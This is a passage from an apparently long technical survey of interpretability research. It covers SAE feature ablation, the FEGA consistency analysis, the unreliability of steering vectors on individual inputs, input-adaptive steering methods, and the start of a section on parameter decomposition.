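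This is good evidence that the hypothesis holds on part of the task. The bucket contains questions about several positions, so many of the swaps inside it should change the answer, and they do. For questions about the middle of the list, the model must rely at least partly on something else, which the partition doesn't identify.

The third test examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents facts about cities. The experimenters trained a variant of the search to find a part of the activation that carries a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. On new pairs, swapping this part changed the language as predicted only 14.3% of the time. About 10% of the pairs in the graph were connected.

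The graph contained two dense buckets, one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy. The remaining cities had very low accuracy. A classifier using SAE features predicted the bucket of new cities correctly 90% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the search separated a few large language groups but did not find a general representation of language.

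The high accuracy inside these two buckets is weaker evidence than the entity-binding result. If both cities are English-speaking, the hypothesis predicts that the answer stays "English" after the swap. But swapping a part of the activation that has no influence on the answer would also leave it at "English". The informative swaps are between cities with different languages, and most of those failed.

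## What removing one SAE feature does across contexts

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by the texts that make it fire, for example "the name Mary". Such a label doesn't show whether removing the feature has the same effect wherever it fires. An experiment on Gemma-2-2B found very few features whose removal changes the output in the same way from prompt to prompt. In a smaller experiment, name features in GPT-2 small came fairly close to this consistency on one kind of prompt.

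### Features for particular names

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small SAE with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's layer-9 activations at the last token of 2,000 prompts. The prompts were like the one about John and Mary and used 16 names. Each name had at least one feature that fired strongly when the name was the right answer (average activation 30 to 52) and weakly when it was the repeated name (0 to 7).

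Munigety then removed the ten most selective features one at a time. The logit difference fell by 0.67 on average on prompts where the feature's own name was the answer, and hardly changed on other prompts. If all 16 names are equally common as answers, the mean effect of such a feature over the whole dataset is 0.67/16, or about 0.04.

The model's lead for the right name averaged 3.71 logits, so losing 0.67 rarely changes the answer. Removing the 15 most selective features together reduced the average lead to 3.33, and the model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts. This is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant pathways for the task, though the conclusion may be true. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so on a prompt where the answer is "Mary", most of the removed features had little to do with the answer. The 15 features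 also accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE.

A feature's selectivity was a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, and removing it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. For "Jane" the ratio was only 19, but the drop was 1.16 logits. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it doesn't establish that more selective features matter less.

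The clean match between features and names also depends partly on the training data. When Munigety tried eight names absent from the SAE's training data, none of the ten features was the most active for any of them. One other feature was the most active for all four of Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate.

### Steady firing, changing effects

Munigety next reworded the prompts to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed an apple to". The model still solved the task, with an average lead of 3.22 logits, and the ten features fired almost as strongly as before. But removing one of them now reduced the lead by only 0.42 logits on average, compared with 0.89 for the original wording. The effect of removing the "Mary" feature fell from 0.92 to 0.74, while the effect of removing the "Sid" feature fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

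These numbers are somewhat noisy. The average effect under the original wording is 0.89 here but 0.67 in the earlier test, and the figure for "Sid" is 0.85 here but 0.34 there. Even compared with the 0.67 average, rewording reduced the effect by more than a third.

A feature's effect is roughly its strength times the output's sensitivity to it. Strength fell by 10 to 20% and the effect by about half, so sensitivity must have fallen by 40 to 50%. Measuring only the features' activity would have shown little difference between the two wordings.

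Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the effect of removing a single SAE feature in four models. A gradient computed on the prompt itself gave the right sign for 91 to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. A linear probe, fitted to how the output varies with the feature's activity across prompts, gave the right sign for only 17 to 35%. Part of the gap arises because the probe uses only the last token, so it misses features that are active only on earlier tokens.

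### One logit change per context

Munigety recorded one number per prompt, the lead of one name over another. Removing a feature can also change the logits of thousands of other tokens. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to find out whether the whole pattern of changes stays the same. For each feature, the method works as follows:

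1. Choose a prompt and a token position where the feature fires. Together they make up a context.
2. Replace the model's activation there with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers and record all the logits.
3. Do the same with x̂ − c·f, the reconstruction without the feature.
4. Subtract the logits in step 2 from those in step 3. The result, Δ, has one entry for every token in the vocabulary.
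5. Repeat for up to 64 contexts.

A negative entry in Δ means that the feature had been raising that token's logit.

Both runs start from the reconstruction so that the SAE's reconstruction error isn't counted as part of the feature's effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns about this problem. Comparing the original activation with an edited reconstruction measures the combined effect of removing the feature and removing the reconstruction error.

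Ordinary zero ablation avoids this by keeping the reconstruction error in both runs. It makes the same edit to the original activation x instead of the reconstruction x̂, so the remaining layers may respond differently. FEGA therefore measures a feature's effect in a slightly altered model. How closely this matches the effect in the original model depends on how good the reconstruction is.

### Separating size from direction

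FEGA next splits each Δ into a size and a direction:

size = √(sum of the squared entries of Δ),

v = Δ / size.

In a vocabulary of three tokens, the changes (−2, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0) have sizes 2 and 4 but the same direction. The change (0, −3, 0) is at right angles to both.

The concentration score measures how well the directions agree. It is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts,

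C = average of vᵢ · vₖ over all pairs with i ≠ k.

C is 1 if every removal changes the logits in the same proportions, and 0 if every removal affects a different token. Opposite effects can make it negative. Suppose removing a feature moves the logits one way in four contexts and exactly the opposite way in four others. Then 12 of the 28 pairs of contexts agree and 16 disagree, so C = (12 − 16)/28, or about −0.14. Hoang and colleagues say that a feature has one shared direction (a "directed ray") if C is at least 0.80.

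A low score can have several causes, so FEGA also tests for other shapes. It goes through the list below in order and assigns the first shape that passes. "Share" means the fraction of the directions' total squared length.

| Shape | Made-up example of what removal does | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Always lowers "France" | C of at least 0.80 |
| One axis | Favours "is" over "are" in some contexts and "are" over "is" in others | One axis has a share of at least 80%, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
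| Several directions | Lowers "France" in some contexts and "euro" in others | Two to four stable clusters, each with C of at least 0.70 |
| Low-dimensional subspace | Lowers "France", "French" and "Paris" in varying proportions | 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions have a share of at least 90% |
| Average direction plus structured variation | Always lowers "France", and shifts "Europe" and "euro" by varying amounts | After subtracting the average, 2 to 4 dimensions account for at least 80% of what remains |

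If no shape passes, FEGA calls the effects diffuse when they clearly spread over many dimensions. Otherwise it leaves the shape undefined. It doesn't classify a feature if removing it has a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts.

### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues expected two kinds of features to behave differently, and they named them after values and pointers in programming. A value is a piece of stored data, while a pointer holds the location of the data.

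A value-like feature represents the same information in every context. For example, a feature for Paris may matter in prompts about the capital of France, European cities or tourist destinations, and removing it might affect similar tokens each time. A pointer-like feature supports the same operation on different content. For example, a copying feature helps the model write "apple" when the prompt repeats a passage containing "apple", and "car" when the passage contains "car", so removing it should affect a different token each time.

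To collect value-like features, they used a test from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark that checks whether a method can change one fact inside a model without changing others. In the version in *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, the aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French. The experimenter trains a mask over the SAE's features that decides which values to copy from a prompt about Tokyo. During training, each feature gets the blend

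(1 − s) × value for Paris + s × value for Tokyo,

where s lies between 0 and 1. Training rewards the answer "Japan" and penalizes large masks, and gradually pushes each s towards 0 or 1. The features that the final mask copies are the value-like set.

The pointer-like features came from four tasks in which the prompt itself supplies a pattern or rule:

- Literal Sequence Copying repeats a random series of words, and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time.
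- Word Content assigns labels to sets of words. If "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", the model has to answer "find" when both appear among unrelated words.
- PrOntoQA uses invented categories, with rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- Token Translation gives a few translated words and asks for another one.

The translation task is a mixture, because the prompt specifies the languages but the model has to know the translation. Each task had 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, in 1,000 families of 50. A feature qualified if it fired at the last token on at least 90% of all prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. This excluded features that fire only on particular words.

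The experiments used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features and trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One was an ordinary ReLU SAE, and one was a TopK SAE, which keeps only the highest-scoring features. The third, a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE, also learns smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. Within each SAE, no feature was in both the pointer-like and value-like sets.

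### Removing the pointer-like features together

A feature can fire on nearly every prompt without contributing to the answer, so Hoang and colleagues removed each task's whole set of pointer-like features at the last token, this time adding the reconstruction error back. For comparison, they removed 20 other sets of the same size whose features fired about as often and as strongly.

In the TopK SAE, removing the nine Word Content features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched control sets left it at 93.6% on average. Targeted removal lowered accuracy more than the average control in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but the size of the drop varied widely. Removing 20 PrOntoQA features from the Matryoshka SAE left accuracy at 17.9%. Removing five copying features from the ReLU SAE left it at 95.7%, slightly below the 98.3% for the controls.

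These results show that most of the sets matter a great deal to their tasks, but not how much any one feature contributes. A few features might account for most of the effect, while the others simply fire on every prompt of that format.

### How many features have a consistent effect

The pointer-like sets contain 239 features, counting a feature once for each task that selected it. In the TopK SAE, four of the five copying features are also Word Content features. FEGA classed 159 of the 239 as having no defined shape, 74 as diffuse, three as having one shared direction and three as lying in a low-dimensional subspace. Leaving out the mixed translation task removes 57 features but changes the proportions little, with 127 undefined, 49 diffuse and the same six features in the other two classes.

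The mask selected many more value-like features:

| Value-like features | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| With enough contexts to classify | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| No defined shape | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Some low-dimensional structure | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| One shared direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
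| One axis or several directions | 12 | 11 | 3 |

The percentages refer to the features with enough contexts. Features with one shared direction are about as rare among the value-like features (0.1 to 1.2%) as among the pointer-like features (1.3%). The main difference is that low-dimensional structure is much more common among the value-like features. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can have a clear meaning and a causal effect without providing a fixed direction for steering the model.

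### How far the counts can be trusted

The finding that single directions are rare holds under any interpretation of the undefined cases, because those features also failed the test for a single direction. But a pass-or-fail count groups near misses with features whose directions don't agree at all. A feature with a concentration of 0.7 fails the test, although random directions in such a large space would score close to 0.

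A sample of only 64 contexts is more likely to overstate a feature's consistency than understate it, so the small sample doesn't seriously weaken this finding either. For example, if a feature behaves differently in 1 context out of 50, a sample of 64 will miss this about 27% of the time.

The comparison between value-like and pointer-like features is less reliable because they were selected differently. The ReLU mask selected about a fifth of the dictionary, and 40% of those features affected the output in fewer than eight contexts. It seems unlikely that all of them represent countries. A pointer-like feature also had to fire on nearly every prompt in a task with many different answers, whereas a value-like feature could qualify even if it fired only on French cities, for which the country is always "France". Some of the difference in structure may therefore reflect how much the answers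 varied. To rule this out, Hoang and colleagues would need to compare features on contexts with equally varied answers.

All the results also come from a single layer in the middle of one model, Gemma-2-2B. Removing a feature always changes the activation at that layer along the same line, f, so any variation in direction comes from the later layers, about half of the model's 26.

The size of the effect depends strongly on depth. Cho and colleagues found that deleting a single-token feature from one family of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B lowered the token's logit by 0.020 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.262 in the last quarter. They didn't compare the directions of the effects, but features near the output may have more consistent effects than those at layer 12 because there are fewer later layers to change them.

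### When a steady function looks scattered

Whether a feature's effects look consistent depends on how they are measured. Suppose a copying feature always adds 2 to the logit of the word to be copied and does nothing else. Removing it lowers the logit of "apple" in one context, "car" in the next and "river" in a third. These changes are at right angles to each other, so the concentration score is 0 and FEGA would classify the effects as diffuse, even though the feature has the same function each time. Measuring the logit of the correct word minus the average of the others would instead give an effect of about 2 in every context.

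Hoang and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the pointer-like results. Under this explanation, a feature can be labeled diffuse whether it reliably performs one operation or does something unrelated on every prompt.

Small changes to irrelevant tokens can also hide a steady effect on the relevant one. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 1 and also moves every other logit up or down by 0.01, in a pattern that differs between contexts. The squared size of the change is

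1² + 256,000 × 0.01² = 26.6,

and "France" accounts for only 1 of this. If the other changes are unrelated, the cosine similarity between two contexts is about 1/26.6, or 0.04. Real logit changes are less free than this, because the model computes all of them from 2,304 numbers, but the score still gives every token the same weight.

Concentration also gives every context the same weight, because only the direction of an effect counts once its size exceeds a cutoff of 10⁻¹². If a feature had strong, identical effects in 32 contexts and negligible effects in unrelated directions in the other 32, its concentration would be about 0.25. FEGA separately reports when effect sizes vary a lot, but this doesn't change the label.

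A feature's effect can be much clearer when measured on a single token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* used each feature's weights to identify the token it should promote most, then measured only that token's logit. Removing the feature changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for matched control features. A feature can therefore have a large and predictable effect on one token, whatever happens to the rest of the vocabulary. But these medians are taken across features, so they don't show how much any one feature's effect varies across contexts.

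### Measuring the right answer instead

If scattered token effects were the whole problem, features should look consistent when we measure the correct answer's lead. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) measures this lead on multiple-choice questions as the logit of the correct letter minus that of the strongest wrong letter, using two Gemma 3 models and eight datasets.

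They searched for SAE features whose activity predicted wrong answers and discarded those that mostly tracked the prompt format, option order, the letter of the correct answer or the topic. This left 55 features that didn't depend on knowing the right answer in advance. They changed these one at a time, in each setting using up to ten prompts where the feature was most active, and compared the results with those from changing randomly chosen active features.

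Changing a selected feature in the question or the options moved the correct answer's lead by an average of 0.187 logits, ignoring sign, compared with 0.146 for random features. The average signed change was close to zero (+0.002 for the question and −0.005 for the options). Among 41,280 interventions, 35 changed a wrong answer to the right one and 36 changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The signed averages are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they appear. The experimenters changed each feature in five ways on each prompt: they set it to zero, set it to its mean, and increased it by three different amounts. Removing a helpful feature lowers the lead and strengthening it raises the lead, so these effects would partly cancel even if the feature worked the same way on every prompt.

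A better test is to keep the question the same and change only its presentation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the prompt template and the order of the options, and checked whether a feature's effect on the correct answer's lead kept its sign. The selected features did no detectably better than random ones, so this measure didn't reveal stable effects here.

But this measure has the opposite weakness to FEGA's. If a feature always promotes the letter A, its effect on the correct answer's lead changes sign when the experimenter moves the correct answer from A to B, as with the made-up feature that always promoted "Mary". The filter might not remove such a feature, because it checks whether the feature's activity depends on the correct letter, and this one could be equally active in both cases. Recording each letter's logit as well as the lead would show whether the feature's function had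 changed or only the answer's position.

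## Steering vectors that work on average and fail on single inputs

Developers often try to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. The effect of this addition varies across prompts, as does the effect of removing a single SAE feature. On many datasets, a vector that promotes a behaviour on average suppresses it on a large minority of prompts.

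### Building a vector and measuring its effect

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA). It uses questions with two possible answers, a positive one that shows the behaviour and a negative one that doesn't. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built their vectors this way:

1. Append the positive answer to a question, run the model, and save the activation at the answer token in one chosen layer.
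2. Do the same with the negative answer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first.
4. Average these differences over all the training questions.

The average is the steering vector v. To steer the model on a new question, the experimenter changes the activation at the last token of the same layer to

x′ = x + λv,

where λ is called the multiplier. A multiplier of 1 adds the average difference once, and a negative multiplier pushes the model away from the behaviour.

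Tan and colleagues measured the model's tendency towards the behaviour by m, the logit difference between the positive and the negative answer. They computed m at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line is the steerability. Since the seven multipliers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 7, the least-squares slope is

steerability = sum of λ × m(λ) / 7.

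A steerability of 2 means that raising the multiplier by 1 adds about 2 logits to the positive answer's lead.

The experimenter can fit the line to the values of m for one example or to their averages over a dataset. Steerability is a weighted sum of these values with fixed weights, so a dataset's steerability is exactly the average of its examples' steerabilities. Opposite effects on different examples can therefore cancel out in the dataset's steerability, as they do in a feature's mean effect.

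### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most contain 1,000 questions that a language model wrote about one attitude or trait, such as narcissism or a desire to avoid being shut down. Steerability varied widely within every dataset. It was negative for some examples, which they call anti-steerable, and these made up almost half of several datasets.

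We would expect a share of one half from a vector unrelated to the behaviour, because it is as likely to push an answer one way as the other. But in some datasets the examples formed two separate clusters, and in some of these one cluster had negative steerability. In those datasets the vector has a systematic effect, and its direction depends on the question.

The choice of layer doesn't explain the failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search on the worst datasets, almost all of them had the same best layer as before. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were also usually hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the datasets' steerabilities in the two models.

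Average steerability also carried over fairly well to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Its rank correlation with steerability on the original prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A developer could therefore find that a vector works on average in several settings without learning that it backfires on many individual questions in each. Safety audits that use steering as a test can miss these failures for the same reason.

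Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar failures on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. All seven kinds of vector raised the average lead of the positive answer, and none was clearly the best.

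Yet the vectors from different kinds of prompt often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, even though they came from the same questions. Success on average is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the direction the model itself uses for a behaviour, since nearly unrelated vectors can steer that behaviour on average.

### Answer position and wording

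Some of the spread comes from the question format. The positive answer can be option A or option B, and in many datasets it can be "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues randomized both, but steerability still depended on them. Most datasets were easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". The easier letter varied by dataset. It was B for one about accepting changes to the model's goals and A for one about self-awareness.

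To see how much such a factor matters, one can split the variance of steerability into two parts:

total variance = variance between group means + average variance within groups.

Take eight made-up examples, four with "Yes" as the positive answer and four with "No".

| Positive answer | Steerability of each example | Group mean | Variance within group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
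| No | 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The overall mean is 1, and each group mean is 1 away from it, so the variance between groups is 1. The variance within groups is 0.5, so the total is 1.5. The wording of the answer therefore explains 1/1.5, or 67%, of the variance. The only anti-steerable example is in the "No" group.

A vector with two constant effects would produce this gap between the groups. For example, each unit of the multiplier might add 1 to the lead of the answer that shows the behaviour and 1 to the lead of "Yes" over "No". These effects add up when "Yes" shows the behaviour and cancel when "No" does. Part of the variation arises because the measure changes sign with the correct answer, as it did for the made-up feature that always promoted "Mary".

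It is less clear how a real vector would get such a component, because a direction for "Yes" should mostly cancel out when averaged over balanced training data. The later layers may instead respond more strongly to the vector when the positive answer is "Yes". Tan and colleagues point out that the bias differs from a model's ordinary preference for certain answers. Such a preference shifts m by the same amount at every multiplier and leaves the slope unchanged, so correcting for the preference doesn't remove the bias.

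In some datasets, answer position and wording explained a large part of the variance in steerability. In others they explained little, and most of the variance still has no known cause.

### A smooth curve over opposite effects

An informal post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, warns that an intervention can raise a dataset's mean while working on only part of the dataset. One of its two examples, both from the author's own research, is an SAE feature that seemed important for prompts like the one about John and Mary. Interventions on the whole dataset supported this, but the feature's activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave". This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small uses different signals for the two name orders.

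The other case is a steering vector for belief in gun rights. The average curve rose smoothly with the multiplier, but the curves for single examples differed widely, and a significant fraction of them fell. A smooth average is no evidence that the examples respond alike. If one example gains 2 logits per unit of the multiplier and another loses 1, their average is a straight line with a slope of 0.5.

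One commenter on the post objected that the weakness isn't specific to SAEs, because every method that averages a model's behaviour over a chosen dataset has it. Another asked what a better measure would be. The author recommended reporting the variance along with the mean, and checking how much of the variance a suspected factor explains.

Reporting the variance helps, but it doesn't show whether any effects are reversed. If a vector has a steerability of 0 on half the examples and 2 on the other half, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. They are also both 1 for a vector with a steerability of 1.5 on 80% of examples and −1 on the other 20%, but this vector steers that 20% in the wrong direction. The share of anti-steerable examples is therefore worth reporting too.

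The author also warned against testing one subgroup after another until something fits, or discarding examples until the variance is small. If researchers try 20 irrelevant ways of splitting a dataset, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the tests are independent. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the split on one half of the examples and testing it on the other.

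### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun and colleagues looked for signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vector. One sign is low directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the activation difference for each training question. If the differences point in many directions, their average describes few of them well. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable samples.

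The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector. In his master's thesis, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures this by the discriminability index,

d′ = distance between the two means / √(average of the two variances).

If the groups have means of −1 and 1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and they barely overlap. If each has a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Steering also worked more reliably on datasets with a higher d′.

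Braun concludes that steering vectors fail because models encode some behaviours in ways too complicated to represent by adding one constant vector. The data fit this view, but they also fit Tan and colleagues' suggestion that a hard-to-steer dataset may mix several behaviours that the model treats separately.

Braun also found directions that completely separated the positive and negative activations of even a poorly steerable dataset. This isn't good evidence that a better steering direction exists, because he tested the directions on the same 1,000 activations he fitted them to. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points under almost any labelling.

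Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. It correlated with steerability at 0.76, and at 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

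In artificial data with a known feature direction, the same ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. This suggests that steering works when the average recovers the right direction, though the paper states explicitly that it hasn't shown that better separation causes better steering.

A developer can use these measures to decide which vectors to distrust, but not to identify the prompts on which a vector will fail. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures on single prompts into types. In the most common type, which accounts for 30 to 90% of failures, the prompt's activation has a negative component along the steering vector. The paper attributes this to the model not encoding the concept on that prompt. It counts a prompt as a failure whenever the target doesn't become the top prediction, so the count includes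 prompts where steering moved the output in the right direction but not far enough.

### Sharp directions

Steering vectors may have wrong-way effects because a small part of the vector has large and erratic effects. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, searched for this part using the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is the negative log probability of a token that signals the behaviour, averaged over 12 prompts. A large second derivative along a direction means the loss curves strongly along it, so a small change to the vector in that direction can have a large effect. They call the 15 directions with the greatest curvature "sharp".

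Azizi and colleagues argue that the later layers determine how strongly steering along a sharp direction affects the logits, and that this strength varies greatly between inputs. In their experiments on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the sharp part made up only 1 to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. Steering with the sharp part alone shifted the output in the wrong direction for 53 to 100% of inputs in each of 36 combinations of model, task and layer. Subtracting the sharp part from the vector outperformed ordinary CAA in all 25 comparisons on open-ended text.

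The evidence that this fixes anti-steerable inputs is weaker. They count an input as going the wrong way if the unwanted token ends up more probable than the target, which can include inputs where steering helped a little but not enough. Removing the sharp part also barely changed the results for the first generated token, where Tan and colleagues measured steerability. The corrected vector is still the same for every input, so it can't fix cases where different inputs need different directions.

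### Vectors tied to the input format

Researchers can also build a steering vector from the outputs of a few attention heads, and how they choose the heads affects which inputs the vector works on. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared two selection rules on seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation in one of three formats: English with open-ended answers, another language with open-ended answers, or English multiple choice.

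The usual rule selects heads by their average causal effect. The experimenters scrambled the examples in a prompt so that they no longer showed the relation, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over all relations and formats. A function vector is the sum of the top-ranked heads' outputs.

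The alternative rule selects heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts show the same relation, whatever their format. Adding up these heads' outputs gives a concept vector. In each of the four models, the two rules' lists of 20 heads had at most four in common.

Function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles when one came from free-answer prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. This difference affected steering, for example, when Llama-3.1-70B was given a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Opiełka and colleagues then added antonym vectors taken from each format.

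| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, free answers | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, free answers | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The token "su" is presumably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", and multiple-choice answers begin with an opening bracket. The function vectors therefore encoded both the relation and the format of their source prompts. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats but generally had weaker effects, especially when the source and target formats matched.

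The average causal effect across all three formats correctly identified heads that strongly affect the answer. But a head can raise the probability of the right answer in every format by producing a different output in each, so a high average doesn't show that its output from one format will work in another.

### Adjusting the strength to the input

If a vector has a steerability of −1 on some input, a multiplier of 1 lowers the positive answer's lead by about 1 logit. Lowering the multiplier to 0 avoids this drop, but only a negative multiplier raises the lead as intended. Only some of the methods that adapt the multiplier to the input can make it negative.

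*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes several methods that adapt steering to each input. CAST decides whether to steer each input at all, so it can avoid steering where it would do harm but can't reverse the steering direction. MERA sets the steering strength in proportion to the activation's distance from the boundary between examples with and without the behaviour.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) instead computes the multiplier from the current activation,

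x′ = x + (c·x + b)d,

where d is the steering direction and training sets the vector c and the constant b. If c·x + b is 2 on one input and −1 on another, the method adds 2d to the first activation and subtracts d from the second. With c at zero, it reduces to ordinary steering with a fixed multiplier.

Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, choose the steering strength for each prompt by trial. They draw several candidate multipliers from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on how similar the prompt's concept vector is to the steering vector. They then test the candidates on the prompt and compare how much each changes the logit difference. On one dataset, their method steered 72.6% of prompts in the intended direction, 30.6 percentage points more than CAA.

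Overall, the method improved the logit difference on just over 77% of prompts, so almost a quarter didn't benefit. Some of the gain probably comes simply from trying several strengths on each prompt. Trying several strengths also requires extra runs and a known pair of answers to compare, and a developer may not have such a pair for open-ended text.

### Adjusting the direction to the input

Changing the multiplier can't help if an input needs a different direction, and *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that inputs often do. It clustered the negative activations and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors differed substantially from the one for the whole dataset. Similarly, Shafran and Geva found that the best directions for a concept have low cosine similarity between contexts.

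Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, turn such clusters into a steering method. For each selected attention head, it works as follows:

1. Group the positive activations into two to six clusters, and the negative activations into the same number.
2. Pair each negative cluster with a positive one so that the directions from negative to positive are as similar to one another as possible.
3. At each step of generation, compare the head's current activation with the stored directions or clusters.
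4. Steer along the direction that fits best, either the one most closely aligned with the activation or the one that belongs to the nearest cluster.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored the answers by multiplying the share that were true by the share that were informative. Choosing the most closely aligned direction raised this score by an average of 34.2% over the unsteered models. CAA raised it by 10.8%, and SEA, the best method that applies the same operation to every input, raised it by 17.4%.

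The new method's lead over SEA depends on a single model, Gemma-2-2B. The new method raised that model's score from only 0.279 without steering to 0.572, a gain of 105%, while SEA slightly lowered it. Across the other five models, the new method improved scores by about 20% on average and SEA by about 21%. The results therefore show a clear advantage over a single fixed vector, but no general advantage over every method that treats all inputs alike.

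A fixed SAE feature did best on one of the other tasks. Adding a feature chosen to reduce toxicity made 91.7% of Llama-3-8B's responses to malicious prompts safe, compared with 84.7% for the better of the two input-dependent versions. But on a task of turning left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, the fixed feature chosen for it succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the better input-dependent version.

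Other methods train a network to produce the change. *Learning to Steer* (2025), which deals with models that process both images and text, trains a small network to predict a steering vector for each query from an activation at the end of that query. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a network that moves each activation in several small steps. The direction of each step depends on the current activation and the target concept.

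Jin and colleagues tested their method on AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2. On concepts it hadn't seen in training, the method scored 1.015 with Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 with Gemma-2-9B. It was the first learned steering method to consistently beat prompting. The paths it learned were curved and differed between tokens, which suggests that much of what a fixed vector misses depends on the input. A developer who uses such a method gains control over the output but can no longer identify one direction as the cause of the behaviour.

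## Training a network to predict which parts matter on each input

The most flexible steering methods train a network to choose an intervention for each input. Researchers can also train one to predict which parts of a model matter on each input, as Arora and colleagues suggest. Parameter decomposition does this for parts of the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and then stay the same for every input. It makes a separate prediction for each part at each token position, instead of giving one average over a dataset.

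### Splitting weights into pieces

A weight matrix W turns an activation x into a new one, Wx. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Mathematicians call each piece a rank-one matrix. It reads one number from the activation and writes that multiple of a fixed direction:

output of a piece = (v · x) u.

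With v = (1, 0), u = (0, 3) and x = (2, 1), the dot product of v and x is 2, so the piece outputs 2u = (0, 6). With x = (0, 1), the dot product is 0 and the piece adds nothing. The weights are the same in both cases, but this piece of them affects the output only for the first input.

A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, just as an SAE can have more features than dimensions. The pieces must add up to the original matrix, whereas an SAE or a transcoder is a separate network that only approximates part of the model.

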